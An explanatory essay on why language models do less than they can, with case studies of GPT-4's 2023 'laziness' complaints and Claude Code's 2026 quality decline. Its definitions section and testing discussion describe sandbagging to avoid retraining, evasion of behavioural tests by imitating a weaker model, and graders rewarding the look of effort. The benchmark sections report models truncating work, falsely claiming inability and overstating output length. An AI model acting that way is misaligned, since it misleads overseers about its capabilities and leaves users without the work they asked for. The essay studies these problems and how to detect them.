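# How hard AI models try: laziness, underelicitation and sandbagging as products of training

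## What it means for a trained model to try

A large language model writes text, and increasingly software, in reply to instructions. The quality of its work depends on both its ability and how much of that ability it applies to the task. Since 2023, users and researchers have recorded many cases in which a model did less than it could, giving clipped answers, leaving code half-written, abandoning long jobs early, or scoring low on tests it could have passed. People call this laziness, underelicitation or sandbagging, but the three terms have different meanings.

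Suppose a user asks a chatbot for 50 plants that tolerate dry shade, and the chatbot lists 12 and adds that there are many others. There are at least four possible explanations for this.

The model may be unable to do more. Perhaps it can name only twelve such plants, or it cannot write a longer list without repeats. In either case, rewording the request will not help.

A limit outside the model may have cut the list short. The developer may have capped the length of replies or chosen a low effort setting, which limits how much the model reasons before it answers. The harness, the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions and controls when a run ends, could also be the cause. A single line in those hidden instructions to keep replies brief would be enough to shorten the list.

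The model may have learned to stop early. If short lists were rewarded in training, the model will tend to write them even when a user asks for a long one and nothing prevents the model from writing it. A second message telling it to continue may produce the remaining items.

Or the model may stop on purpose because of the consequences of a full answer. This is far-fetched with garden plants, but more plausible on a test of dangerous knowledge if the model has information that a high score would lead its developer to retrain it or restrict its use.

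The user sees the same twelve plants in every case. To tell the explanations apart, someone has to lift the cap, reword the request, or train the model further on long lists, and then check whether the output changes. If the model lists fifty plants after the request is reworded, it was able to do so all along. Success after further training is harder to interpret, because training can also teach a model a new ability.

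### Terms for a weak answer

In ordinary use the terms overlap. Each has one meaning here.

| Term | Meaning | The twelve plants |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a model can do under the best prompting, tools and training that anyone has tried on it | If the model cannot do more, twelve is the limit of its capability |
| Elicitation | Drawing out a capability by prompting, tools, more computation or further training | Any attempt to get the other 38 |
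| Underelicitation | A gap between a model's capability and its observed performance, whatever the cause | Fits an outside limit, a learned habit and a deliberate stop |
| Effort | How much of its capability, and of the tokens and steps open to it, a model applies to a task | Can be full even at twelve, if the model has no more to give |
| Laziness | Doing less than the user asked while able to do more | Fits a learned habit of stopping |
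| Sandbagging | Doing worse on purpose because of what the result will lead to | Fits a deliberate stop only |

The word "laziness" usually describes people and suggests a motive, which the definition leaves out. A model that sandbags also does less than it could, so its behaviour counts as lazy too, but the word "sandbagging" adds a claim about why. Definitions of sandbagging vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as performing below capability on evaluations, "potentially" to avoid scrutiny or restrictions, which includes cases with no motive. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, reserves the word in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* for models that underperform strategically. The stricter definition is more useful for distinguishing causes, but applying it requires more evidence.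 Developers can also have a motive to understate what a model can do, since a high score on a test of dangerous skills may oblige them to add safeguards or delay a release.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to ask whether a model is trying without making assumptions about its inner life. The paper defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". To measure it, the researchers test the model on the separate parts of a task, estimate how well it would do on the whole task if it used those abilities fully, and compare that estimate with how well it does. A model that is bad at measuring things will build a poor tower out of blocks, but it can still be fully goal-directed if it makes full use of the abilities it has. Much earlier work in AI safety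 took success at the task as the sign of goal-directedness, and so did not separate a lack of ability from a failure to use it. The paper does describe models as "motivated" or "unwilling", but the calculation uses only scores, and its accuracy depends on the estimate of what the model can do.

### Why tests bound capability only from below

That estimate is the hard part. Passing a test honestly shows that a model can do what the test requires, but failing shows only that it couldn't do so with a particular prompt, set of tools and amount of computation. Somebody else may later find a combination that works better.

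*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI in offensive security, applies the point to developers' own tests. A developer's result depends on the prompts, harness and training budget the developer used, and an outside group with better software or a different guess about the model's strengths can get a higher result. The paper asks developers to publish such results as lower bounds and to disclose the conditions behind them. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report on AI models, goes further and treats any capability claim that omits those conditions as a claim about one test configuration. It cites work by METR, an organisation that measures how well models carry out long tasks, which found that the choice of elicitation affected results on certain tasks far more than the choice of model version. If that holds widely, many published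 statements that a model "cannot" do something show only that the testers' methods did not get the model to do it.

Besides the effort spent on the model, a second difficulty lies with the grader, the human, model or program that scores the answers. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) treats every participant in a test as something that sorts inputs into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. Suppose the model draws every distinction that its grader draws, and some finer ones. If the model also has an accurate picture of how the grader sorts inputs, it can ignore its finer distinctions and answer as a coarser model would, and the grader cannot detect this. But if the model cannot tell apart two inputs that the grader separates, it has to answer both in the same way, and a grader that tries both will catch the mistake. A test of this kind can therefore show that a model draws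 at least certain distinctions, but not that it draws no others. Mahran concludes that no test of behaviour alone can detect a model that imitates a weaker one exactly.

This proof shows what could happen. It assumes that a model can produce any pattern of replies that its distinctions between inputs allow, and it does not address whether a real model could work out and sustain a perfect imitation. It also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task without being sufficient. For example, a program that copies its input can tell all inputs apart without understanding any of them.

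*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a check for deliberate underperformance from forensic neuropsychology, where clinicians use it on patients who may be feigning memory loss. On a multiple-choice test with four options per question, a person who knows nothing scores about 25 out of 100 by chance, so someone who scores 5 has almost certainly recognised the right answers and avoided them. The check can't detect someone who aims for 25. When told to underperform, the small models in the paper drifted towards particular answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

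One better run is enough to show that a model had underperformed, but failed attempts don't show that it was doing its best, no matter how many there are.

### Tokens, reasoning and what they cost

Letting a model write more is often the easiest way to get a better result. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it, including what the model has already written. This means the model can use an intermediate result in later steps once it has written it down. Developers therefore train models to write out a chain of thought, which is the working that comes before the answer.

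Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until someone grinds it, and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then justifies each line, though it concedes that a sugar cube is white. A reasoning model first goes through the clues, compares a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

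How much the extra writing helps depends on the task. *More compute, more capability* (AISI, 2026) describes tests of agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, with much larger token budgets than usual. Going from one million to ten million tokens raised performance on two sets of software tasks by about 25%. In AISI's own collection of short hacking exercises, agents solved around 8% of the tasks only once the budget passed ten million tokens. No model completed a longer exercise, which AISI estimates would take a human expert some 20 hours, until the budget reached at least 30 million. AISI argues that if a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do.

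Using more tokens does not always improve a model's performance. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model levelled off within its usual token budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running its code. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* finds diminishing returns and then a plateau for models from every period it examines. The two findings are compatible, since performance can still be rising at the point where most testers stop and level off later. Some tokens are also wasted on reasoning that is irrelevant or circular, as Bengio and colleagues note.

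Every token takes computing time, which costs money. Developers commonly charge business customers by the token, and users have to wait while a model reasons. AISI estimates that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that would take a person a minute, millions on an hour-long task and billions on a week-long one. These figures are loose. AISI also says that token use grows roughly in proportion to human time, but strict proportion would give much smaller numbers for the longer tasks. Either way, a model that reasoned at length about every request would be slow and expensive, and many of its answers would be no better.

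So developers want models to stop working at the right point. OpenAI's 2024 *Introducing the Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, lists "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among the defaults. Both aims are reasonable, but they conflict. A developer can let the user choose the balance through an effort setting, or train it into the model with a length penalty, which lowers the training score for each token used.

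### How a model gets its habits

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Bengio and colleagues describe training in stages, and each stage can affect how much work the finished model does.

Pretraining comes first and uses the most computation. The model receives an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token. When a prediction is off, the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely. After weeks or months, the model can continue almost any kind of text. Along the way it learns facts, languages and people's writing habits, including the habit of abridging. A writer may give four examples, then write "and so on" and leave the remaining cases to the reader, and a model trained on such text can do the same.

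Developers then turn this predictor into an assistant. They usually train it first on examples of good replies, then use preference training, also called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two or more answers to a request, and graders choose the one they prefer. Because human graders are slow and costly, developers commonly train a second model to predict their choices and use it to score millions of answers. The procedure then adjusts the first model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The model learns whatever the graders favoured. If they didn't count the items and favoured answers that looked complete, it learns to write answers that look complete.

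A further stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses a program instead of opinion to judge the model's answers, for example by checking whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. The model attempts each problem many times, the program scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make responses like the successful ones more likely. This kind of training contributes much to long reasoning. On hard problems, attempts that work through the steps succeed more often, so training strengthens that habit.

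If the plant list were a training task, the model might write fifty plants in one attempt and twelve good ones under a confident heading in another. A grader that counts the plants will score the full list higher, and training will make full lists more likely. A grader that reads a few lines and judges the general impression may score them equally, in which case a length penalty will favour the short one. Training updates the weights according to the score, with no separate measure of whether the model tried. It therefore strengthens whatever behaviour came before a high score, which may have been honest work or a good imitation of it.

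Whether optimisation rewards effort or only the appearance of effort depends on the grader. A program that checks every step of a formal proof will reject a proof with a missing step, however finished it looks, so the model has to do the work to get the score. A review of the medical literature has no such checker, and a grader with only ten minutes will judge the review by how thorough it seems.

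## GPT-4's short answers in late 2023

In November 2023 users of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, began to complain that it had become lazy. Paying subscribers were using versions of GPT-4, the company's most capable model at the time. *Has ChatGPT really gotten 'lazy'?* (Matsakis, 2023) collected some of the complaints. Matthew Wensing, a startup founder, asked for a list of upcoming calendar dates, and the chatbot first suggested that he try a different tool. When he asked for roughly 50 lines of code, it wrote a few examples as a template for him to finish the job himself.

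Two OpenAI employees publicly blamed a known software bug for at least some of these cases. Matsakis thought the model could still do the work, since rephrasing the request sometimes worked. She also pointed out that short answers save money. A research firm had estimated that ChatGPT cost nearly $700,000 a day to run, and OpenAI had just paused new subscriptions for lack of capacity. But she found no evidence that the company had shortened the answers on purpose.

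In early December, OpenAI replied on X that it had not updated the model since 11 November and was looking into the problem, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*. It added that the problem might affect only some prompts, and that staff and customers could take a long time to notice such a pattern. It also explained that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ in writing style and in how often they refuse.

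This rules out fewer explanations than it seems to. GPT-4 Turbo, the version in question, was new that month, so anyone who compared it with the GPT-4 of the summer was comparing two different models, and the new one could have been lazier from the start. A developer can also change the hidden instructions given to a model without changing its weights.

On 25 January 2024 OpenAI released a revised version. *New embedding models and API updates* (OpenAI, 2024) describes it as more thorough at tasks like writing code and "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". OpenAI had now officially acknowledged the problem, but The Decoder noted that it did not explain what it had fixed, so outsiders could not tell whether the cause lay in training, in the hidden instructions or somewhere else.

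### The winter break hypothesis

Users proposed that GPT-4 did less in December because people work less then. This is possible in principle, since models pick up writing habits in pretraining. If people write less around the holidays, a model could do the same when its instructions contain a December date. TechRadar's *AI might take a ‘winter break’* attributes this explanation to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School.

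Rob Lynch, a developer, tried to test whether GPT-4 Turbo gives shorter answers in December. He gave it a coding task many times, with a date in either May or December in the hidden instructions. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that the December answers were about 5% shorter, but cautioned that the hypothesis remained unproven. Saleem was less cautious in *A Statistically Significant Test Proves That OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo is Particularly Lazy*.

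Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, could not reproduce the result. According to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, he objected that Lynch's test assumed answer lengths follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, when they do not. A test suited to non-normal data showed no significant difference. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reported that he also thought the gap was too small for users to notice.

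The objection that answer lengths are not normally distributed matters mostly in small samples. The average of several hundred lengths is still close to normally distributed, so a comparison of averages can be sound. A rank test does not assume normality. It sorts all the answers by length and checks whether one month's answers cluster at the short end.

Sample size matters more. Suppose the tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference *d* between the two averages. If *s* is the standard deviation of the lengths, the number of answers needed for each month is roughly

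n ≈ 16 × (s / d)²

If the standard deviation of answer length is 30% of the average, detecting a 5% difference between two months takes about 576 answers from each. If it is 15%, about 144 are enough. A failed replication with far fewer answers would be weak evidence against a difference. A positive result would also be weak evidence if the tester had tried several pairs of months and published the one that differed. Twelve months make 66 possible pairs, and at a 5% false-alarm rate about three of them would look significant by chance.

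The test would also need many different tasks, because repeated answers to one prompt show only how the model handles that prompt. The tester should alternate the two dates so that a change on OpenAI's servers affects both months equally. Counting finished parts would be better than counting words, since an answer can be 5% shorter and still complete.

Even if the effect were real, one of this size would explain little of the episode. Wensing received a few examples instead of 50 lines, a much bigger shortfall than 5%, and the complaints had started before December.

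### Counting the missing parts

Paul Gauthier measured laziness more directly, with a benchmark designed to provoke lazy coding. He develops Aider, a program that language models use to edit code files. Aider's *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes 89 tasks based on nine popular open-source projects. In each task, the model must take one function out of a larger block of code and make it stand alone. This is close to cutting and pasting, but the model has to write out the whole function again. A lazy answer replaces some of it with a comment such as "…include original method body…". A program then checks that the file is still valid code and that the moved function is about as long as the original. Gauthier calls this a basic sanity check, since it does not establish that the new code works.

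The November version of GPT-4 Turbo passed 20% of the tasks when Aider asked for edits as pairs of passages, one to find and one to replace it with. It passed 61% when Aider asked for a unified diff, a common format that marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus. The model and the tasks were the same, so the 20% score was a case of underelicitation. Gauthier guesses that the model writes more rigorously in a format that programs usually read. Other remedies that users had been sharing, such as telling the model that they were blind, had no hands or would tip $2,000, lowered the scores.

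The pass rate measures more than laziness. When the model scored 20%, it failed about 71 tasks but left lazy comments in only 12. With unified diffs, it failed about 35 and left such comments in 4. Most failures must have involved something other than lazy comments, such as edits that did not match the original file or code left out without a comment. Gauthier also picked tasks that provoke laziness, so the benchmark does not measure how often ordinary users encountered it. On his older set of 133 short exercises, GPT-4 Turbo was typically lazy on two or three.

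The June 2023 version of GPT-4 passed 59% of the tasks with unified diffs, although 28% of the files were too long for its context window. It therefore passed about four in five of the tasks it could attempt, which lends some support to the view that the older model worked harder. But those tasks had shorter files, which were probably easier.

OpenAI's January release did not clearly help. Aider's *The January GPT-4 Turbo is lazier than the last version* reports that it scored below the November model with unified diffs but above it with the search-and-replace format. The next version, in April, scored 34%, which made it the laziest GPT-4 Turbo model so far, according to Aider's *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision is a step backwards for coding* (2024). On the short exercises it scored 62%, just below the 63% to 66% of the other GPT-4 models. This suggests a change in habits more than a general loss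 of coding ability, although short exercises would not reveal a new difficulty with long files.

*LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested for the same behaviour in prose by giving 26 models requests with a stated length. The 10,800 requests combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words, and three kinds of instruction ("equal to", "at most" and "at least"). Most models managed short lengths but wrote far too little on long ones. When asked for at least 1,024 words, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell short by 3% on average. When asked for at least 8,192, it fell short by 83%, typically writing about 1,400 words. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini fell short by only 12% at that length.

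Output limits are unlikely to have caused the shortfall, because the longest text the researchers requested fit within every model's maximum output. They distinguish models that cannot sustain a long text from those that use "lazy strategies", such as ending early or falsely claiming to be unable to comply. These strategies became much more common beyond 4,096 words, and at 8,192 words they appeared in more than 10% of answers on average. Of the 26 models, 18 scored below 40 out of 100 on requests for at least 8,192 words, so lazy strategies explain only part of the shortfall if their share was not far above 10%.

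Some of the rest may come from an inability to count. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to add a word count to each answer, models that wrote too little also tended to overstate how much they had written. GLM-4-9B-Chat, a small open model, gave the number in the instruction even when its answer was far from that length. A model that can't accurately track how much it has written can stop short without having learned to prefer stopping. The refusals also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so preference training is not their only source.

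Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, counted the parts missing from answers as well as the words. They tested GPT-4o and a reasoning model made by the Chinese company DeepSeek, but the study was very small, with three prompts and five reported results. They ran each prompt once as written and once with an added instruction to be as exhaustive as possible.

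| Model | Request | Words by default | Words when told to be exhaustive | Missing from the default answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Five topics in quantum mechanics | 313 | 552 | Two topics |
| GPT-4o | Eight problems in aligning AI with human values | 299 | 269 | Three problems |
| GPT-4o | A 1,000-word essay | 326 | 988 | Two-thirds of the length |
| DeepSeek | Five topics in quantum mechanics | 152 | 414 | Most of the expected content |
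| DeepSeek | A 1,000-word essay | 130 | 712 | Seven-eighths of the length |

The 988-word essay shows that GPT-4o could write at the length requested. The cause of the difference in length is unclear because Ma and Liu also raised the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The 326-word result may also be atypical, because the same model nearly always came close to a 1,024-word minimum in the far larger LIFEBench sample.

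Besides counting items, they checked each answer for expected keywords and concepts. The answer that listed five of the eight alignment problems scored 0.90 out of 1 on that check, so a grader that relied on it alone would have rated the answer almost complete.

Ma and Liu suspect that preference training taught the models to be brief. They did not test this, and graders often favour longer answers. The models may also leave out part of an answer because they fail to keep track of many instructions at once. A model that follows each instruction 90% of the time, independently of the others, would follow all ten only 35% of the time. Ma and Liu cite an experiment in which GPT-4o did so about 15% of the time.

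### What user complaints are worth

These benchmarks show that models left out work users had asked for, including some that the models could have done. They do not show how far the complaints of November 2023 reflected a change in the model. People seldom post about answers that are fine, so nobody knew what share of requests went wrong. Once people were calling the model "lazy", users may also have noticed short answers they would have ignored before. Users have since made similar complaints about many models, including Anthropic's Claude in 2026.

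Complaints that a model has gotten worse sometimes reflect a real change. In its coverage of the laziness complaints, CIO Dive reported that James Zou of Stanford and his colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 became significantly worse over time in some respects. Zou warned that a model that suddenly gets lazy can break any software that depends on its output.

But the people judging a model can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) looked for such a change in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and then choose one, call a tie, or say that both are bad. The study followed pairs of models whose weights did not change, using 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024.

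For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when visitors cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

Chen and colleagues checked whether harder prompts, changes to the website or changes in how companies ran the models could have caused the rise. It was 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts and 1.16 among models whose answers kept a stable length. The arrival of harsher voters did not fully explain the rise either, because individual voters also became harsher, by 1.90 points a month. The later newcomers joined, the stricter they were from their first vote.

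The most likely explanation is that people got used to better models, although the data cannot prove it. The average quality of the models on the site rose at a nearly steady rate, so the analysis cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that grew over those months. The votes also don't show whether people demanded more or just read more closely. The analysis treats votes from the same network address as coming from the same voter, although several people may share an address, and the records don't include the text of prompts or answers.

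Rising standards can explain a general sense that a chatbot is getting worse, even when it has not changed. They are a weaker explanation for a burst of complaints within a few weeks, because a drift of less than two points a month is slow. They cannot explain a countable omission, such as giving five items when the user asked for eight, which falls short whatever the reader's standards are.

For that reason, Wensing's report of getting a few examples instead of 50 lines is better evidence than a remark that ChatGPT feels lazier, though it is still a single case. Anyone who suspected a decline could have gathered stronger evidence at the time, because OpenAI still offered developers the original GPT-4 from March 2023. They could have sent the same requests to the old and new models many times and counted the parts each one finished.

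## Why Claude Code did less work in spring 2026

The complaints about GPT-4 in 2023 were mostly based on single examples. When users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, made similar complaints in spring 2026, one of them had two months of records. Claude Code reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and it saves a log of each session.

On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip maker AMD, filed a complaint on Claude Code's GitHub issue page. VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse* gives the complaint's title as "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". According to TechRadar, she wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences. The numbers in the complaint came from the programmer Ben Vanik, according to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026).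 He published the analysis as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), and Claude wrote the text from his logs.

### What the logs recorded

The analysis covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April. They contain 234,760 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file or running a search.

| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
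|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

Editing a file without reading it causes recognisable damage. In Vanik's projects, the model inserted new code between a comment and the function the comment described.

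The model also seemed to reason less. Claude Code stopped displaying the model's reasoning in early March, but each block of reasoning still carried a signature, a string whose length had a correlation of 0.971 with the length of the reasoning in the 7,146 blocks that had both. Estimated from signature length, the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February, and to about 600 after 12 March. The analysis's explanation is that Anthropic had cut the model's reasoning and that, without room to plan, the model did whatever took the least effort, such as editing without reading or stopping to ask whether it should go on.

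These counts are better evidence than a feeling that Claude had become lazy, because users' rising standards cannot change how many files a model reads. But the comparison is rougher than it looks in the table. The percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and nearly 15,000 in the last. Vanik had also gone from running one to three sessions at a time to running five, ten or more across ten projects, so the work had changed too. And the number of files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the last week of January to 6.3 the following week, while he was still happy with the results.

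Some of the most quoted numbers are even less reliable. Vanik wrote a script that scans the model's closing message for phrases such as "good stopping point" and makes it continue. The script fired 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before that. But he added each phrase after an incident, so the lack of earlier hits partly reflects when he wrote the script. The total of 173 also doesn't match the breakdown by type, which adds up to 149, or the one by date, which adds up to 176. The analysis also reports that requests to Anthropic's servers rose 80-fold from February to March. But it counts only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts in February, and every prompt should need at least one request, so the February records are probably incomplete.

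Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on the forum Hacker News as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning changed only the display. He added that when Claude read the logs for Vanik, it might have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning. His reply doesn't refute the estimate from signatures, and the February decline came while the reasoning was still visible. Cherny also named two changes, one in February and one in March, that could have shortened the reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by the company's responses.

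The company's 23 April post-mortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The first was a lower effort setting.

### How an effort setting works

On 4 March Anthropic changed Claude Code's default effort from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program appeared to have frozen.

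Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control* explains that with more effort, the model reasons longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work. Anthropic's technical documentation, *Effort*, calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It changes how readily the model keeps working, rather than stopping it when a fixed number of tokens runs out, and it affects everything the model writes, including tool calls. On long agent tasks at low effort, Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from later in 2026, is more likely to stop early or skip a search or a check, which users who did not know about the setting would call lazy.

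According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the system controls effort by writing an effort value into the model's prompt. The weights stay the same, and the model responds to the value because it was trained to.

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes one way to do this in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). During reinforcement learning, each prompt includes an effort level from 1 to 100, and the penalty for length shrinks as that level rises. The procedure does not directly compare answers written at different levels, such as a brief one at low effort and a thorough one at high effort.

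Suppose a correct answer earns one point, and a check that takes 5,000 tokens raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%. The check then earns an extra 0.1 points on average. If the penalty at low effort is 0.04 points per thousand tokens, the check incurs a penalty of 0.2 points, so the model learns to skip it. If the penalty at high effort is 0.01 points per thousand tokens, the check incurs a penalty of only 0.05 points, so the same model learns to do it.

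DeepSeek trained its model on a limited set of effort levels, but the model also responds to values in between. *e1* (2025), a study of a related method, found that a model trained to follow an effort value on mathematics questions also followed it in other subjects. Anthropic may train Claude differently, but Claude can likewise do much or little work on the same request with the same weights.

A developer then has to choose which effort levels to offer. Anthropic picks points on the curve of quality against tokens that give users a useful range, and makes one the default. The best point depends on the task. *Effort is not a difficulty setting* (Saxton, 2026) reports 18 runs of a mid-tier model at low, medium and high effort on a small coding task and ten maths problems. Every run got full marks, and high effort took about 50% longer than low effort on the coding task. On tasks this easy,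 quality has already levelled off at low effort. Too much effort can even lower quality, because a model that keeps reasoning when it has no new evidence to consider may abandon a good answer.

An average over many tasks is therefore a poor guide for people with hard ones. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly lower quality and much shorter waits on most tasks. Suppose nine out of ten tasks in a test are easy and give the same results at both effort levels, while success on the hard tenth falls from 60% to 40% at medium effort. The average success rate drops by only two points, but an engineer with only hard tasks loses a third of their successes.

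Anthropic announced the change inside Claude Code and later made the setting more prominent, but most users stayed on medium. On 7 April, Anthropic restored the higher default and called the change "the wrong tradeoff". The level names do not mean the same thing on every model. Cherny said "medium" corresponded to a value of 85, while DeepSeek's "high" is 75 on its own scale. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had again made medium the default for one of its large models, Claude Opus 5.5. This does not necessarily repeat the March mistake, because a newer model may do more at medium than an older one did at high.

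### The deleted reasoning and the 25-word limit

The second change was meant to save time. Anthropic's servers keep a processed copy of a recent conversation, called a cache, so that they do not have to reprocess it for every message. The cache is deleted after an hour without activity, which makes the next message slow and expensive. On 26 March Anthropic shipped a change that was meant to shorten the conversation by deleting the model's older reasoning once, when the user returned after such a break.

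Because of a bug, the deletion happened on every later turn too, so once a session had been idle for an hour, the model kept only its most recent block of reasoning. It could still see its edits and the results of its tool calls, but not its reasons for them. If it had rejected a repair two turns earlier because the repair would break another part of the program, it might now propose the same repair again. This looked careless to the user, although the model may have been reasoning as hard as before on each turn. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April and believes the deletions also made the cache useless in these sessions, which would explain why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

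The third change was a line added to the hidden instructions. Claude Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to write a lot, so Anthropic told it to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time to measure the effect of each. In one evaluation, this line lowered performance by 3% for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April.

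The post-mortem does not explain why shorter remarks would lead to worse code. A model may use the text between tool calls to record what it has found and what to do next, so shorter remarks would leave it fewer notes to build on. It may also respond to an instruction to be brief by doing less of everything. A final answer of 100 words leaves little room to list unfinished work, so part of the apparent laziness could be incomplete reporting.

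### Why Anthropic's tests missed the problems

The tests showed a small loss of quality at lower effort, but Anthropic misjudged how much it would matter to users.

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, automated tests and daily use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, whereas a typical test starts a new session and runs without a break. Many employees were also using a different version of Claude Code from the public one. Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to spot, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. Some customers, though, worked mostly in such idle sessions. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a note on the post-mortem, the programmer Willison (2026) estimates that he spends more time in them than in new ones.

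Several weeks of testing showed no harm from the instruction to be brief, because the set of evaluations was too narrow. A 3% loss is also hard to detect. If 3% means that the share of solved tasks fell from 70% to 67%, the sample-size formula from the winter break test gives about 3,700 runs with each version of the instructions for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Running the same tasks with both versions reduces that number, but a few hundred runs could still easily miss it.

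The three changes also reached different users at different times, so users' reports suggested a vague and inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic could not distinguish this from the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic has since promised to test every change to the hidden instructions on a broad set of evaluations for each model, and to release risky changes gradually.

### The decline that began in February

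InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes the symptoms in Laurenzo's audit as closely aligned with the three causes. The dates support this only in part. User interruptions rose from 5.9 per 1,000 tool calls in mid-March to 11.4 in the last days of the audit, which overlap with the first week of the caching bug. But the audit ended on 1 April, before the 25-word limit existed, so it can't show the effects of that change.

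The bigger problem is that most of the decline came before any of the three changes. Files read per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 in mid-February. The reasoning was an estimated 560 characters long in the first days of March and about 600 after the default effort setting changed. If the estimate is sound, the lower setting did not noticeably shorten the reasoning.

A better candidate is the February change that Cherny had named. On 9 February, with Opus 4.6, Claude Code began to use adaptive thinking by default, which lets the model decide on each turn whether to reason and for how long. The audit's baseline for reasoning ended one day earlier, so it may come partly from an older model, and the analysis does not separate sessions by model. The new model, adaptive thinking and the change in Vanik's own work could each have contributed.

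Cherny had more direct evidence against adaptive thinking. After reading five transcripts from a user whose sessions had all run at high effort, he wrote as bcherny that the model had produced no reasoning on the turns where it made things up, including part of a code revision's identifier and a list of software packages. The turns with long reasoning were correct. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off, but another user who did so reported equally poor results. The post-mortem does not list adaptive thinking among the causes. In *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz still found problems with adaptive thinking in the next model.

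The post-mortem also leaves out a complaint that InfoQ found on Reddit. Users there noticed that Claude Code passed jobs to Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, more often than they expected. Those jobs ran on different weights under the same product name.

Many users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power, but in Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), the company denied that its changes to the default level of reasoning had anything to do with a shortage. Less reasoning saves both time and money, so the change fits either motive. Vanik looked for rationing by comparing hours of the day. After 8 March, the reasoning was about 18% shorter outside American working hours than during them, the reverse of what users had expected. Vanik still concluded that the amount of reasoning depended on the load, partly because the hourly figures varied more than before.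 However, one of the most extreme hours had only 13 blocks.

### What a drop in effort can show

Anthropic maintained that "the models themselves didn't regress", as Mint's *Did Anthropic ‘dumb down’ Claude Code?* reported. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights to confirm this, but anyone can send the same request to the same model at two effort levels and see that the amount of work changes. A model that reads fewer files this month than last may have a lower effort setting, a shorter memory or one new line in its instructions, so the drop alone is not evidence that training has changed its disposition.

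To show a change in the model, a tester would need to run the kind of repeated comparison that was possible with GPT-4, while also keeping the effort level and instructions fixed and starting a fresh conversation each time. The benchmark scores that users shared in April did not meet this standard. According to Techzine, the researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that the scores came from different sets of tests and differed little where the sets overlapped.

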